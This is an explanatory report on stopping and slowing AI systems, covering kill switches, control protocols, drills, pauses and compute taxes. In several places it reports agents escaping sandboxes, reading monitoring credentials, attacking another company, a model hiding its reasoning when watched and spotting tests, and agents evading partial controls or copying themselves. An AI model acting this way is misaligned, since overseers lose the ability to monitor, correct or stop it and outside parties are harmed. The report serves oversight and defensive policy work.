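If twenty agents log in with the same key, revoking the key stops all twenty. If an agent uses an employee's account, stopping the agent locks out the employee. To act on one agent alone, an operator has to give each agent its own identity and record what it does, who launched it and which other agents it has started. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should take an inventory of their agents and divide them into small groups, each with access the company can revoke.

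Control Room, which OpenAI announced on November 9, 2026, applies this idea to the company's research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each research job gets a unique number, which it sends with every request for a model's output. The software running the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitoring system has ordered a stop, Control Room denies permission. The order covers every model the job uses, so responders would not have to search for separate runs as they did in July.

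According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, output ends within 35 seconds of the decision. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the program behind the job may keep running without the model. A script an agent had already written could therefore finish its work. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room or how many of those stops were false alarms.

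Businesses can buy similar controls. In November the security company CrowdStrike introduced an AI Kill Switch that ends an agent, prevents it from restarting and cuts it off from the customer's network. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews, in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time". Events in July suggest he is right, because OpenAI could stop its agents easily once it knew what they were doing.

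### Are partial measures fast enough?

The switch is rarely the slowest part of stopping an agent. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. The 30-minute rule for staff starts only after that alert, so an agent could run for an hour before anyone orders a stop. Control Room's 35 seconds would add only 1% to that hour. At the pace of the July 11 attack on Hugging Face, 35 seconds allows about three actions. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes another agent that got out of a training sandbox and ran for two and a half hours.

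A more serious worry is that a capable system could defeat partial measures one after another. An agent that hits a rate limit could open new accounts, and one that loses a tool could write a replacement. Each measure would also give the system time to prepare for the next. Against such a system, operators should use several measures at once or go straight to a full stop. None of the six measures would reach a model that had copied itself to other people's servers. Stephen Casper of Harvard told Mother Jones he fears such copying could be only months away.

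It is hard to know in advance which incidents call for steering an agent rather than stopping it. Check Point would immediately and automatically stop an agent that an outsider had hijacked. It prefers steering for what it considers the much more common problem, an agent that pursues its own task too single-mindedly. But Check Point counts the attack on Hugging Face as an example of this more common problem, and steering would have been a very risky response to 700 agents breaking into another company. A better test than the cause is whether the agent has already got around a restriction, because the operator then has little reason to trust the next restriction.

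### The British guidance

The NCSC published non-binding interim guidance on autonomous agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorized actions, and is working on formal guidance to replace it. In *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, Turner quotes the central recommendation that operators should "always be able to 'pull the plug'" immediately. The guidance treats stopping an agent as a problem of the whole system around it. Ending the agent's process may not be enough, so operators should also be able to restrict its network access quickly and cut its connection to the model.

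Most of the other recommendations make such a stop possible, or limit what an agent can do before it happens:

- Each agent should have its own identity, only the permissions its task requires, and credentials that expire as soon as is practical. A proxy can add a credential to a request so that the agent never sees it.
- Operators should keep the agent's transcripts along with network and access logs, where possible in a form nobody can alter, and watch them in close to real time.
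- A named person or group should be responsible for what the agent does.
- Outsiders should be able to tell whose agent is contacting them, for instance from its IP address or a label in its messages.

The last recommendation might have saved days in July, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing whom to call. But it would have helped only with traffic that came directly from OpenAI, and the agents passed many of their instructions through public websites.

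The NCSC also warns operators not to rely on written instructions to an agent. During a long task, software may compress the agent's working text to save space and drop an important restriction. An order to stop that is written only in a prompt is similarly weak. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people are there to intervene. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), earlier international advice from the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent.

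### An agent that sends payments

Suppose a company's AI agent pays suppliers. At 9:00 it begins to pay forged invoices, ordering one $5,000 payment a minute. The payment system holds each order for 30 minutes before the money leaves. An accountant notices at 10:00, after the agent has placed 60 false orders. Half, worth $150,000, have gone out, and the other half are still on hold.

| Action, taken alone at 10:00 | New false orders | $150,000 waiting | $150,000 already sent |
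|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | End, unless other software has its credentials | Leaves by 10:30 | Gone |
| Revoke its credentials | End, unless it has others | Leaves by 10:30 | Gone |
| Freeze its pending payments | Keep arriving, but wait in the queue | Stays | Gone |

Freezing the payments is more urgent than stopping the agent, though the accountant may want to stop the agent first. The company loses $5,000 every minute, so spending ten minutes on the agent first would cost $50,000, while a new false order can't cost anything for half an hour. The company still needs all three measures, because a frozen queue would keep filling with false orders, and genuine suppliers would wait for their money while staff sorted through it. If the agent had used the finance department's shared login, staff would have to freeze everybody's payments.

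None of the three brings back the money already sent. The company can ask the receiving banks to return it, but the recipients may have moved it on. The company also can't take back bank details the agent has revealed or emails it has sent. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly* passes on advice that companies should be able to reverse an agent's actions as soon as something looks wrong. That is much less realistic for payments than for deleted files, which the company can restore if it keeps backups on disconnected drives, as ICAEW recommends. Payments through an instant system such as FedNow in the United States arrive within seconds and are final, so there would be no queue to freeze unless the company added its own delay.

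A limit set beforehand would have done more than any of these responses. A ceiling of $50,000 a day would have stopped the agent at 9:10, after ten orders. An alert then would have given staff about 20 minutes to freeze the queue before any money went out.

### Drills

In September Casper knew of no public evidence that AI companies hold fire drills, but some have since turned out to hold exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said in October that its teams "discuss and work through" possible scenarios. Anthropic declined to comment. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints the Axios report behind that story, says the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress now, and that executives want to shape the laws leaders would turn to after a first disaster. Talking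 through a scenario is useful, but it doesn't test whether a switch works. As of early December, no leading AI company appears to have publicly reported shutting down a running frontier model in a drill.

Real shutdowns provide some of the same evidence. Anthropic showed in June that it can withdraw two models from all its customers in under five hours. Jack Clark, one of its founders, says most major laboratories can shut down their systems. But Rai reports in *AI firms may need mandatory 'kill switches', says Anthropic co-founder* that Clark also asks whether a third party could verify this. The June withdrawal did not test whether Anthropic could find a hidden copy or revoke credentials that an agent had stolen.

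Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organization tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are no longer doing anything. The drill should test the agents as a team, because testing one alone would miss things they can do together. The agents in the July incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

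One successful drill is weak evidence that a switch works. Even after ten successes in ten drills, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 drills without a failure. No company will shut down its main product 59 times, but a company could revoke a test agent's credentials every night. Narrow controls therefore have an underrated advantage, which is that operators can test them often enough to find out whether they work.

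### Triggers, contacts and backups

Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* reports that Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School calls a kill switch an "ecosystem of actions" and says companies have no hope of making one work without the right policies. The most important policy is a trigger, a condition under which staff must act. Feldgoise and colleagues note that refineries and chemical plants have systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. AI companies can use an agent's spending, a jump in its requests or an attempt to reach a blocked address as triggers, though they have no reading as clear as the pressure in a tank. OpenAI's 30-minute rule covers training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. The monitoring behind it adds about 20% to the computing those models need.

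Triggers also help keep managers from using partial measures as an excuse to put off a full stop. Suppose an agent does $10,000 of damage an hour, and managers with no other option take one hour to shut it down, so the total damage is $10,000. A rate limit applied immediately would cut the damage to $4,000 an hour, but if it reassured managers so much that they waited four hours to shut the agent down, the total would be $16,000. The rate limit makes things worse if it delays the full stop beyond two and a half hours. If a timer turned the rate limit into a full stop after two hours unless a named person decided otherwise, the damage by then would be $8,000.

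That person needs the authority to stop an agent "immediately, without a meeting", as Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. They also need a list of people to call. For the payment agent, it would include the bank's fraud desk, the cloud provider and the owner of every account the agent can use, with numbers that work at night. Staff should keep a copy where the agent can't change or delete it.

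Stopping an agent also leaves its work half done. Check Point gives software migrations and customer requests as examples, and warns that people will look for ways around security tools that interrupt work too often. So for each important task, a company needs a safe point to pause, and a person or simpler program that can take over. Small companies will find this hardest. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that large companies can afford to invest in a wide range of models, while smaller ones are likely to depend on the same few.

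### Switches as targets

Every control gives attackers something new to break into. Someone who took over the system that issues agents' identities could lock out all of a company's agents at once, or create a new one with whatever access they liked. Agents might also turn the controls off themselves. In July, agents read credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The NCSC advises running agents on separate computers from the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The off switch should be kept out of agents' reach for the same reason.

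Designers also have to decide what happens when the control system breaks down. If agents can continue without it, an agent could escape control by disabling it. Control Room instead blocks all requests when it is unavailable. An attacker who brought it down would halt OpenAI's research, which would be expensive but probably not dangerous. The same design in a hospital's software could hurt patients, so a hospital would need a backup that can do the essential work without the agent.

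Companies can reduce the danger by making it easier to stop an agent than to restart it. For example, one employee on duty could stop any single agent, while stopping all agents at once or restarting one would require two people. Someone who stole that employee's password could then stop agents one at a time, but could not restart any.

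## Slowing development: pauses, caps and taxes

The next, more capable model may be able to get around better switches and regular drills. Governments or companies could delay it by pausing training, or by capping or taxing the computing power that goes into AI research. These measures are meant to give people more time to prepare for an emergency. They take months to have much effect, so they are no use once an emergency has begun.

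The idea of slowing AI development gained support in the fall of 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow down enough for risk prevention to keep up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly agreed, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. But nobody has settled what pacing would mean in practice, as Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*.

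### Overhang

A month's delay is more useful at some times than at others. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026), Felipe Calero describes a "critical window", the range of capability just below the dangerous level, where preparation does the most good. In this window, safety researchers can experiment on models that closely resemble the ones they worry about, and can use those models to speed up their work. The window probably has no sharp boundaries, and people may not know when they are in it. Staying in it longer also gives thieves more time to steal the weights.

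A short pause may add no time in the window, because of what researchers call an overhang. It builds up and is released in five steps:

1. A government bans training runs above a certain size for six months.
2. Chip makers keep improving their chips, so a run of any given size gets cheaper.
3. Researchers keep improving their algorithms in smaller experiments, so any given ability takes less compute.
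4. When the ban ends, developers can afford a much larger run than their last one and get more out of it. Investors who expect a big jump may also put in more money.
5. Capabilities then grow faster than usual until they have made up some or all of the lost ground.

Suppose capability starts at zero and normally rises by one point a month, and the critical window runs from 24 to 36 points. In the rows marked "catch-up", capability rises by two points a month after the pause until it reaches the level it would have had without the pause.

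| Policy | Month the window opens | Month it closes | Months in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Six-month pause now, no catch-up | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Six-month pause now, catch-up | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Pause in months 18 to 24, catch-up | 27 | 36 | 9 |
| Pause in months 30 to 36, catch-up | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Half speed throughout the window | 24 | 48 | 24 |

Slowing development helps most inside the window. A pause that ends shortly before the window makes things worse, because developers then rush through the first part of the window. This is Calero's main objection to the best-known pause proposal, the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4.

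However, the table covers only months in the window. If developers do not catch up, an early pause still delays the danger by six months. That time is useful for preparations that don't require studying a more capable model, such as repairing old software in hospitals.

### The case for pausing anyway

Nobody knows how much of the progress lost during a pause developers would later make up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that they would catch up partly but not fully. Developers learn from each training run how to do the next, so skipping a generation of models is hard. AI products also bring in revenue and investment that pay for further progress, and AI tools speed up research. A pause would weaken all of these effects.

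Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model one such link, in which spending on compute also improves algorithms. In their model, growth in the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is proportional to growth in compute. A limit on compute would then slow algorithms too, leaving less of an overhang. But the model rules out explosive progress from software alone, one of the outcomes supporters of a pause most want to prevent.

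An overhang causes harm only when a restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it. Supporters of a long halt therefore reply that the overhang argument applies to badly designed pauses. They would keep the halt in place until researchers agreed on how to proceed safely, and would also restrict progress in chips and algorithms. The ten-year plan to make only chips with no practical use for training attempts to do this for hardware. The forum post *We're not ready* suggests small advances with a pause after each, perhaps for decades.

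This reply is sound but incomplete, because an overhang causes trouble even while a halt lasts. Calero points out that as chips and algorithms improve, more countries and companies can afford to break the limit, and each has more to gain by doing so. A halt that also restricted chips and algorithms would avoid this, but it would require policing factories and research worldwide.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has the opposite worry, that a pause would break the momentum of investment and start an "AI winter" from which progress might not recover. If that is right, there would be little overhang. Critics of a pause can't rely fully on both objections.

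Some people want a pause because they think dangerous models are very close. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, thinks AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. If Christiano is right about the timing, the critical period has already begun, and the objection that a pause now would be too early no longer applies.

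### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the second half of 2026. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks over Astra's hacking abilities, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. OpenAI used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests.

The testers of GPT-6.2 Astra told OpenAI that they could not judge whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. More weeks of testing are of limited use if the model can recognize the tests.

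On November 30, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

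Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research are exempt.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect of both measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates this effect. If Anthropic kept up the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, the wait would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

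Lifland says the six weeks have little effect because research continues. Calero cites an estimate, from one company in one year, that final training runs use only about a tenth of an AI company's research compute. By a rough calculation, much simpler than the group's model, leaving that tenth idle for 42 days would delay progress by about four days if progress were proportional to research compute. In practice, researchers would use the chips for other experiments, and pretraining would benefit from the results once it started.

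The 14-day wait slows development more because it applies to every new model. Each model starts helping to build its successor two weeks late, and the delays add up.

Anthropic, however, wanted time to protect its weights and improve alignment before it had a more powerful model, so two to three days is a poor measure of what it was trying to do. If the extra weeks prevented a theft, they would be worth far more than the forecast suggests.

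Outsiders can't easily check any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26 had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the delay is probably real.

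### Why companies rarely slow down alone

Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. Anthropic therefore risks a good deal to postpone dangerous capabilities by a few days. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a pause by one laboratory would only "change who the front-runner is".

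Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have let the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. 80,000 Hours expects competitive pressure to grow as AI does more of the research. If a rival's AI systems could do four months of today's research in one month, a company that paused for a month would fall four months behind.

Rules that applied to all companies at once would remove much of this problem within one country. Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether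 Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's essay does not make this clear, so he may object to any pause or only to one that leaves out some of those countries.

### Calero's layered proposal

Calero asks which instruments would work best if governments decided to slow AI development, though he is not sure that a slowdown is or ever will be desirable. He recommends three restrictions on research and a separate tax on the use of finished models.

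| Instrument | What it limits | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap on research compute | All the compute a company may use for research in a year | Prevent sudden dangers, such as a misaligned model or catastrophic misuse |
| Progressive tax below the cap | Research compute above a tax-free amount | Give society more time to adapt |
| Cap on single training runs | The compute in any one run | Stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one giant model |
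| Tax on deploying highly capable models | The use of models that replace workers | Slow the loss of jobs |

He mainly targets research compute because most algorithmic improvements come from experiments rather than final training runs. A cap on training runs alone would not limit those experiments. A company could earn a higher research cap by showing that it can manage faster progress safely, which would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety.

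To see how the research tax would work, suppose a unit of compute costs $100 million and the cap is 100 units a year. The first 40 units are tax-free, the next 30 are taxed at 20%, and the last 30 at 100%. A company that uses 90 units pays $9 billion for the compute, plus $600 million in tax on the middle band and $2 billion on the top band. Its last unit costs twice as much as its first, so it will drop its least promising experiments. A startup that uses 10 units pays no tax.

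Calero's deployment tax would rise with a model's capability because he assumes that stronger models are more likely to replace workers than to help them. He would switch to a flat rate if job losses turned out to depend on how much people use AI of any kind, and he would not impose the tax if AI did not replace workers at all. A separate instrument for jobs fits Tinbergen's rule that independent goals need independent instruments.

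He rejects two simpler measures. A flat tax on all AI output would burden harmless uses as much as dangerous ones. A ban on new data centers would restrict the use of existing models as much as the development of new ones. It would also restrict specialized systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

### Prices and quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman compared taxes and caps as ways to regulate an activity in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). A tax fixes the price of the activity and lets companies choose the amount, while a cap fixes the amount. A regulator who knew exactly what the activity was worth to companies could get the same result with either. Regulators don't know this, so taxes and caps lead to different errors.

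Suppose a regulator believes that the first unit of research compute is worth 100 to companies and that each further unit is worth 1 less. When companies use 50 units, the harm from one more is 50. The best amount therefore seems to be 50 units, and the regulator can either cap use at that amount or charge a tax of 50 per unit. If every unit turns out to be worth 20 more than the regulator thought, companies will still use 50 units under the cap but will use 70 under the tax.

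| Rise in the harm from one more unit, per unit used | Best amount | Loss from the cap | Loss from the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68 | 182 | 2 |
| 4 | 54 | 40 | 640 |

When each further unit does only slightly more harm than the last, the tax loses almost nothing, while the cap prevents valuable research. When the harm from each further unit rises steeply, the tax lets companies go far into dangerous levels of development. If *d* is the rate at which the harm from one more unit rises and *b* is the rate at which its value to companies falls, the loss from the tax is (*d*/*b*)² times the loss from the cap, so the tax is better when *d* is smaller than *b*.

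Calero similarly concludes that caps suit harm that jumps at a threshold, while taxes suit harm that rises smoothly. He therefore proposes a cap for catastrophic risk and taxes for social disruption.

Weitzman's comparison can favor a tax even when the harm comes in a single jump, if nobody knows where the threshold is. Suppose a catastrophe that costs 1,000 will happen if research passes some level, and that level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units. Each unit of research then adds a 1% chance of catastrophe, or an expected harm of 10, so the expected harm rises steadily. The argument for a cap gets stronger as tests narrow down where the danger begins. It is also stronger if the catastrophe is irreversible, because raising a cap slowly gives people a chance to see warning signs first.

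A fixed tax also slows AI research less as the research becomes more profitable, because companies will pay the tax and do more research, as they do in the example. This reduces the overhang somewhat, but it happens just as models become more capable, so somebody would have to keep raising the rate.

### Measuring and evading the limits

Research compute is harder to measure than a single training run because it is spread over thousands of experiments. Some uses are also hard to classify, such as having a model write practice problems for its successor or using one in the finance department. Calero would count any compute the company controls if the results benefit its research in some way. Auditors could roughly check the total by subtracting the compute used to serve customers from the compute the company owns.

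A dishonest company could label research as customer service, or split into several companies, each with its own cap, unless regulators counted related firms together. The cap on single runs helps because a very large run is hard to disguise. But that cap protects less every year as algorithms improve, and enforcing it depends on monitoring the chips.

Even if every company complies honestly, a cap set at the same level for all of them holds back only the leaders, so their rivals catch up. More companies would then be close to the dangerous level at once, and any one of them might make a mistake. A weakness of the deployment tax is that customers can switch to open-weight models if it gets too high.

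AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes an alternative that may be easier to audit. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results and code they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Regulators wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research, because a company that used this compute for other research would have to publish that too, giving it to competitors.

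However, a percentage does not limit the total. If a company doubled its compute every year, its 5% would equal 40% of its original compute after three years. The group would therefore adjust the percentages according to regular measurements of what the models can do.

It also suggests letting companies use AI for AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule slows progress most at high levels of capability, where extra time is most valuable, while the percentages slow it most at low levels. Auditors would have to judge whether a task counted as AI research, which the group thinks they could do with some practice.

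### When to start

A slowdown may not work at all if it begins too late, but starting too early wastes time at a stage of AI development when little useful work can be done. To decide when to start, Calero would watch tests of dangerous abilities, the unemployment rate, and the share of compute that companies devote to AI systems doing their own research. Because committees are slow, he suggests automatic circuit breakers, or a schedule of limits that takes effect unless someone overrides it.

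Many proposals would instead wait until a model reaches a dangerous level of capability and then require its developer to prove that it is safe. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so companies under pressure would probably get approval for weak arguments. The Astra case supports his argument.

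The AI Futures Project would sharply slow AI development once companies would rather lose all their human programmers than stop using AI. Its members' median estimates for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive measures would already be worthwhile, but all want a moderate trial slowdown now so that officials learn how to run one. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are less sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the costs. They would set thresholds in advance and, if AI research crossed one, encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest work.

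With tests this unreliable, scheduled limits that apply by default are safer than limits that must be triggered at the right moment. They would also cost more if the danger turned out to be small.

### China and the limits of acting alone

President Trump's worry about China has led him to reject calls for a slowdown, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. Observer reports concern in China that the American calls are a coordinated attempt to stop the country from catching up.

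The United States probably has some room to slow down alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have already proven, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely.

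A year may not be enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, which requires an agreement with China. Under the group's preferred plan, described in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*, the two countries would pause frontier development together for a couple of years. American officials may also never consider their lead large enough to slow down. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people in Washington had no clear answer when asked how far ahead the country would have to be.

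The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the rivalry may be less hopeless than it looks. People often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. But in his example, a country faces a 10% risk of human extinction if neither side races to build superintelligent AI, 50% if it races alone, and 60% if its rival gets there first.

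Suppose a country values a future it leads at 100, a future its rival leads at 40, a shared future at 70 and extinction at 0. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning. The table shows the average result for the country that is choosing.

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Go slowly | 63 | 16 |
| Race | 50 | 33 |

Each country does best by doing what the other does. This is a stag hunt, in which trust matters much more than in a prisoner's dilemma. A government that expects its rival to race may race too, and so cause the race it expected. But this holds only if both sides take the danger seriously. With these values, a country that puts the extinction risk from racing alone below 37% will race even if its rival goes slowly.

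Carlsmith supports building the ability to slow down, but he describes several ways in which using it could backfire:

- International limits could concentrate power over AI in a few hands, since somebody has to enforce them and decide who may continue.
- Careful countries could lose ground to authoritarian ones.
- A badly designed slowdown could cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.
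- An overhang could hit a society that has had no time to get used to the intermediate models.

AI Futures Project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against an overhang under an international agreement. Neither side could then benefit from the stockpile of chips if the agreement collapsed. A country that slowed down alone for a year would stockpile far fewer chips, but it would have only that year to make its models safe.

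## Slower instruments that reduce the need for an emergency stop

A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time well, and some of the best uses have little to do with AI models. The expected yearly harm from AI emergencies is roughly the yearly chance of an emergency times the chance that the fast levers fail to stop it times the damage when they fail. With invented figures of 10%, 20% and $100 billion, that is $2 billion a year. Slow instruments can make an emergency less likely, give overseers earlier warning so that the fast levers fail less often, or limit the damage. Halving all three figures would cut the expected harm to $250 million a year.

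| Instrument | Main effect | Time to take effect (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching software | Makes an emergency less likely | Days to months for each flaw |
| Screening DNA orders | Makes an emergency less likely | Months to years |
| Backup systems | Limit the damage | Weeks to months |
| Liability and insurance | Make an emergency less likely | Years |
| Incident reporting and whistleblower protection | Give earlier warning | A year or more to pass a law, then days for each report |
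| Evaluators inside AI companies | Give earlier warning | One or two months to start, and several more to publish |
| Conditions on electricity connections | Give earlier warning and limit the damage | Years |
| Measures aimed at researchers | Make an emergency less likely | Months to years |

Most of the evidence comes from other industries, because hardly anyone has used these instruments on AI for long enough to measure the results.

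### Resilience

In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Fifty-nine days later, the WannaCry worm used the flaw to lock the files on more than 200,000 computers. It disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England, and Britain's National Audit Office found that fairly simple precautions would have protected them. A researcher triggered the worm's kill switch by registering a web address that it checked, which stopped it from spreading but did not unlock the computers it had already locked.

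Patching software works whichever model an attacker uses, including a stolen copy that nobody can find. AI can also help defenders find flaws. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had identified thousands of previously unknown flaws by April. The main weakness is that finding a flaw doesn't repair it. Hospitals may run old equipment for years without updates, and publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was.

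DNA screening could stop someone from turning an AI model's advice into a biological weapon. Companies that make DNA to order compare each request with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In a 2025 study led by Microsoft researchers, the team used AI tools to redesign known toxins, and screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. But screening helps only if companies do it properly. When MIT researchers ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers in 2023, 36 shipped them. Laboratories can also buy machines that make DNA on site, which would need their own screening.

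Backup systems limit the damage from an attack and make a shutdown less disruptive, so officials can order one sooner. The shipping company Maersk lost most of its network to the NotPetya malware in June 2017. It rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but only because a power failure in Ghana had happened to disconnect one copy of a crucial database. A company that relies on backups should keep one offline on purpose and practice restoring from it. The main objection is the expense of maintaining a second system that may never be needed.

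Barnett and Scher doubt that investing in defense can make widely available AI safe, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, seem much easier to use than to defend against. Their concern is a good reason not to rely on resilience alone, but it applies less to software. A company can send a software fix to millions of devices within days, whereas making and distributing a new vaccine takes months.

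### Liability and insurance

If a developer has to pay for the harm its models cause, it has a financial reason to prevent that harm. But a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 2% to 1%. It prevents $1 billion of harm on average, so it is worth taking. But a company with only $5 billion in assets would save just 1% of them on average, or $50 million, so it would not take the precaution.

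Compulsory insurance could correct this. If the company had to buy $60 billion of insurance, and the insurer judged the risk accurately, taking the precaution would lower the premium by about $600 million, so the company would take it.

The best evidence on how liability and insurance affect safety comes from road traffic. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied American "no-fault" laws, which limit drivers' right to sue one another after an accident, and estimated that the reduced liability increased traffic deaths by about 6%. They also found that deaths rose as more drivers bought insurance, probably because insured drivers took less care. An AI insurer would therefore have to inspect developers and charge careless ones more, or its coverage could make developers less careful.

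Insurers have little data for setting AI premiums, and in late 2025 some large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Even a well-established scheme may cover only part of a disaster's cost. The American nuclear industry's insurance pool provides about $16 billion for an accident, while the Fukushima disaster has cost Japan well over $100 billion.

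Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want legislatures to reform tort law, the law of compensation for harm, because it's unclear whether current rules give AI companies the right incentives. Courts may soon show how well existing law works. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and its attorney general cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A final judgment could take years, although the threat of one may change a company's behavior much sooner. Liability is least useful against the worst disasters, because nobody might be left to sue or to pay compensation.

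### Reporting and whistleblowing

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about their approach, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines. The US government then set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, which NASA has run since 1976. Flying has become much safer since, though nobody can say how much the reports contributed.

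OpenAI staff noticed the message board used by its agents in May 2026 and again in June. Both occasions were near misses. California's reporting law covers serious incidents, so it probably would not have required OpenAI to report either one. A channel for reporting near misses might have reached someone who recognized the danger before July.

Reporting can require very little of companies. Winter and Bullock say that under a rule the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to email the Commerce Department once every few months. The administration never finalized the rule, and the department abandoned it after Trump revoked the order it was based on. The main criticism of reporting is that it achieves little if the agency has too few experts to understand the reports, or if companies fear that what they disclose will leak.

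Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. A study of frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 found that employees exposed 17% of them and the Securities and Exchange Commission only 7%. Those employees were exposing illegal conduct, but an AI company can create a serious danger without breaking any law.

American protections are weaker when the danger an employee reports breaks no law. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that California protected employees who reported violations of the law, but protected reports of catastrophic AI risk only from employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing that risk. An engineer in another department who noticed a danger might have no protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced by Republican senator Chuck Grassley, would cover reports to the government of "substantial and specific"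 dangers to public safety or national security. US law already protects railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. EU protection has covered violations of the AI Act since August, but generally does not cover dangers that break no law.

Critics worry that employees could use whistleblower protections as cover for taking trade secrets. Requiring whistleblowers to report to a designated agency with secure channels, as Winter and Bullock propose, would reduce that risk.

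### Evaluators inside AI companies

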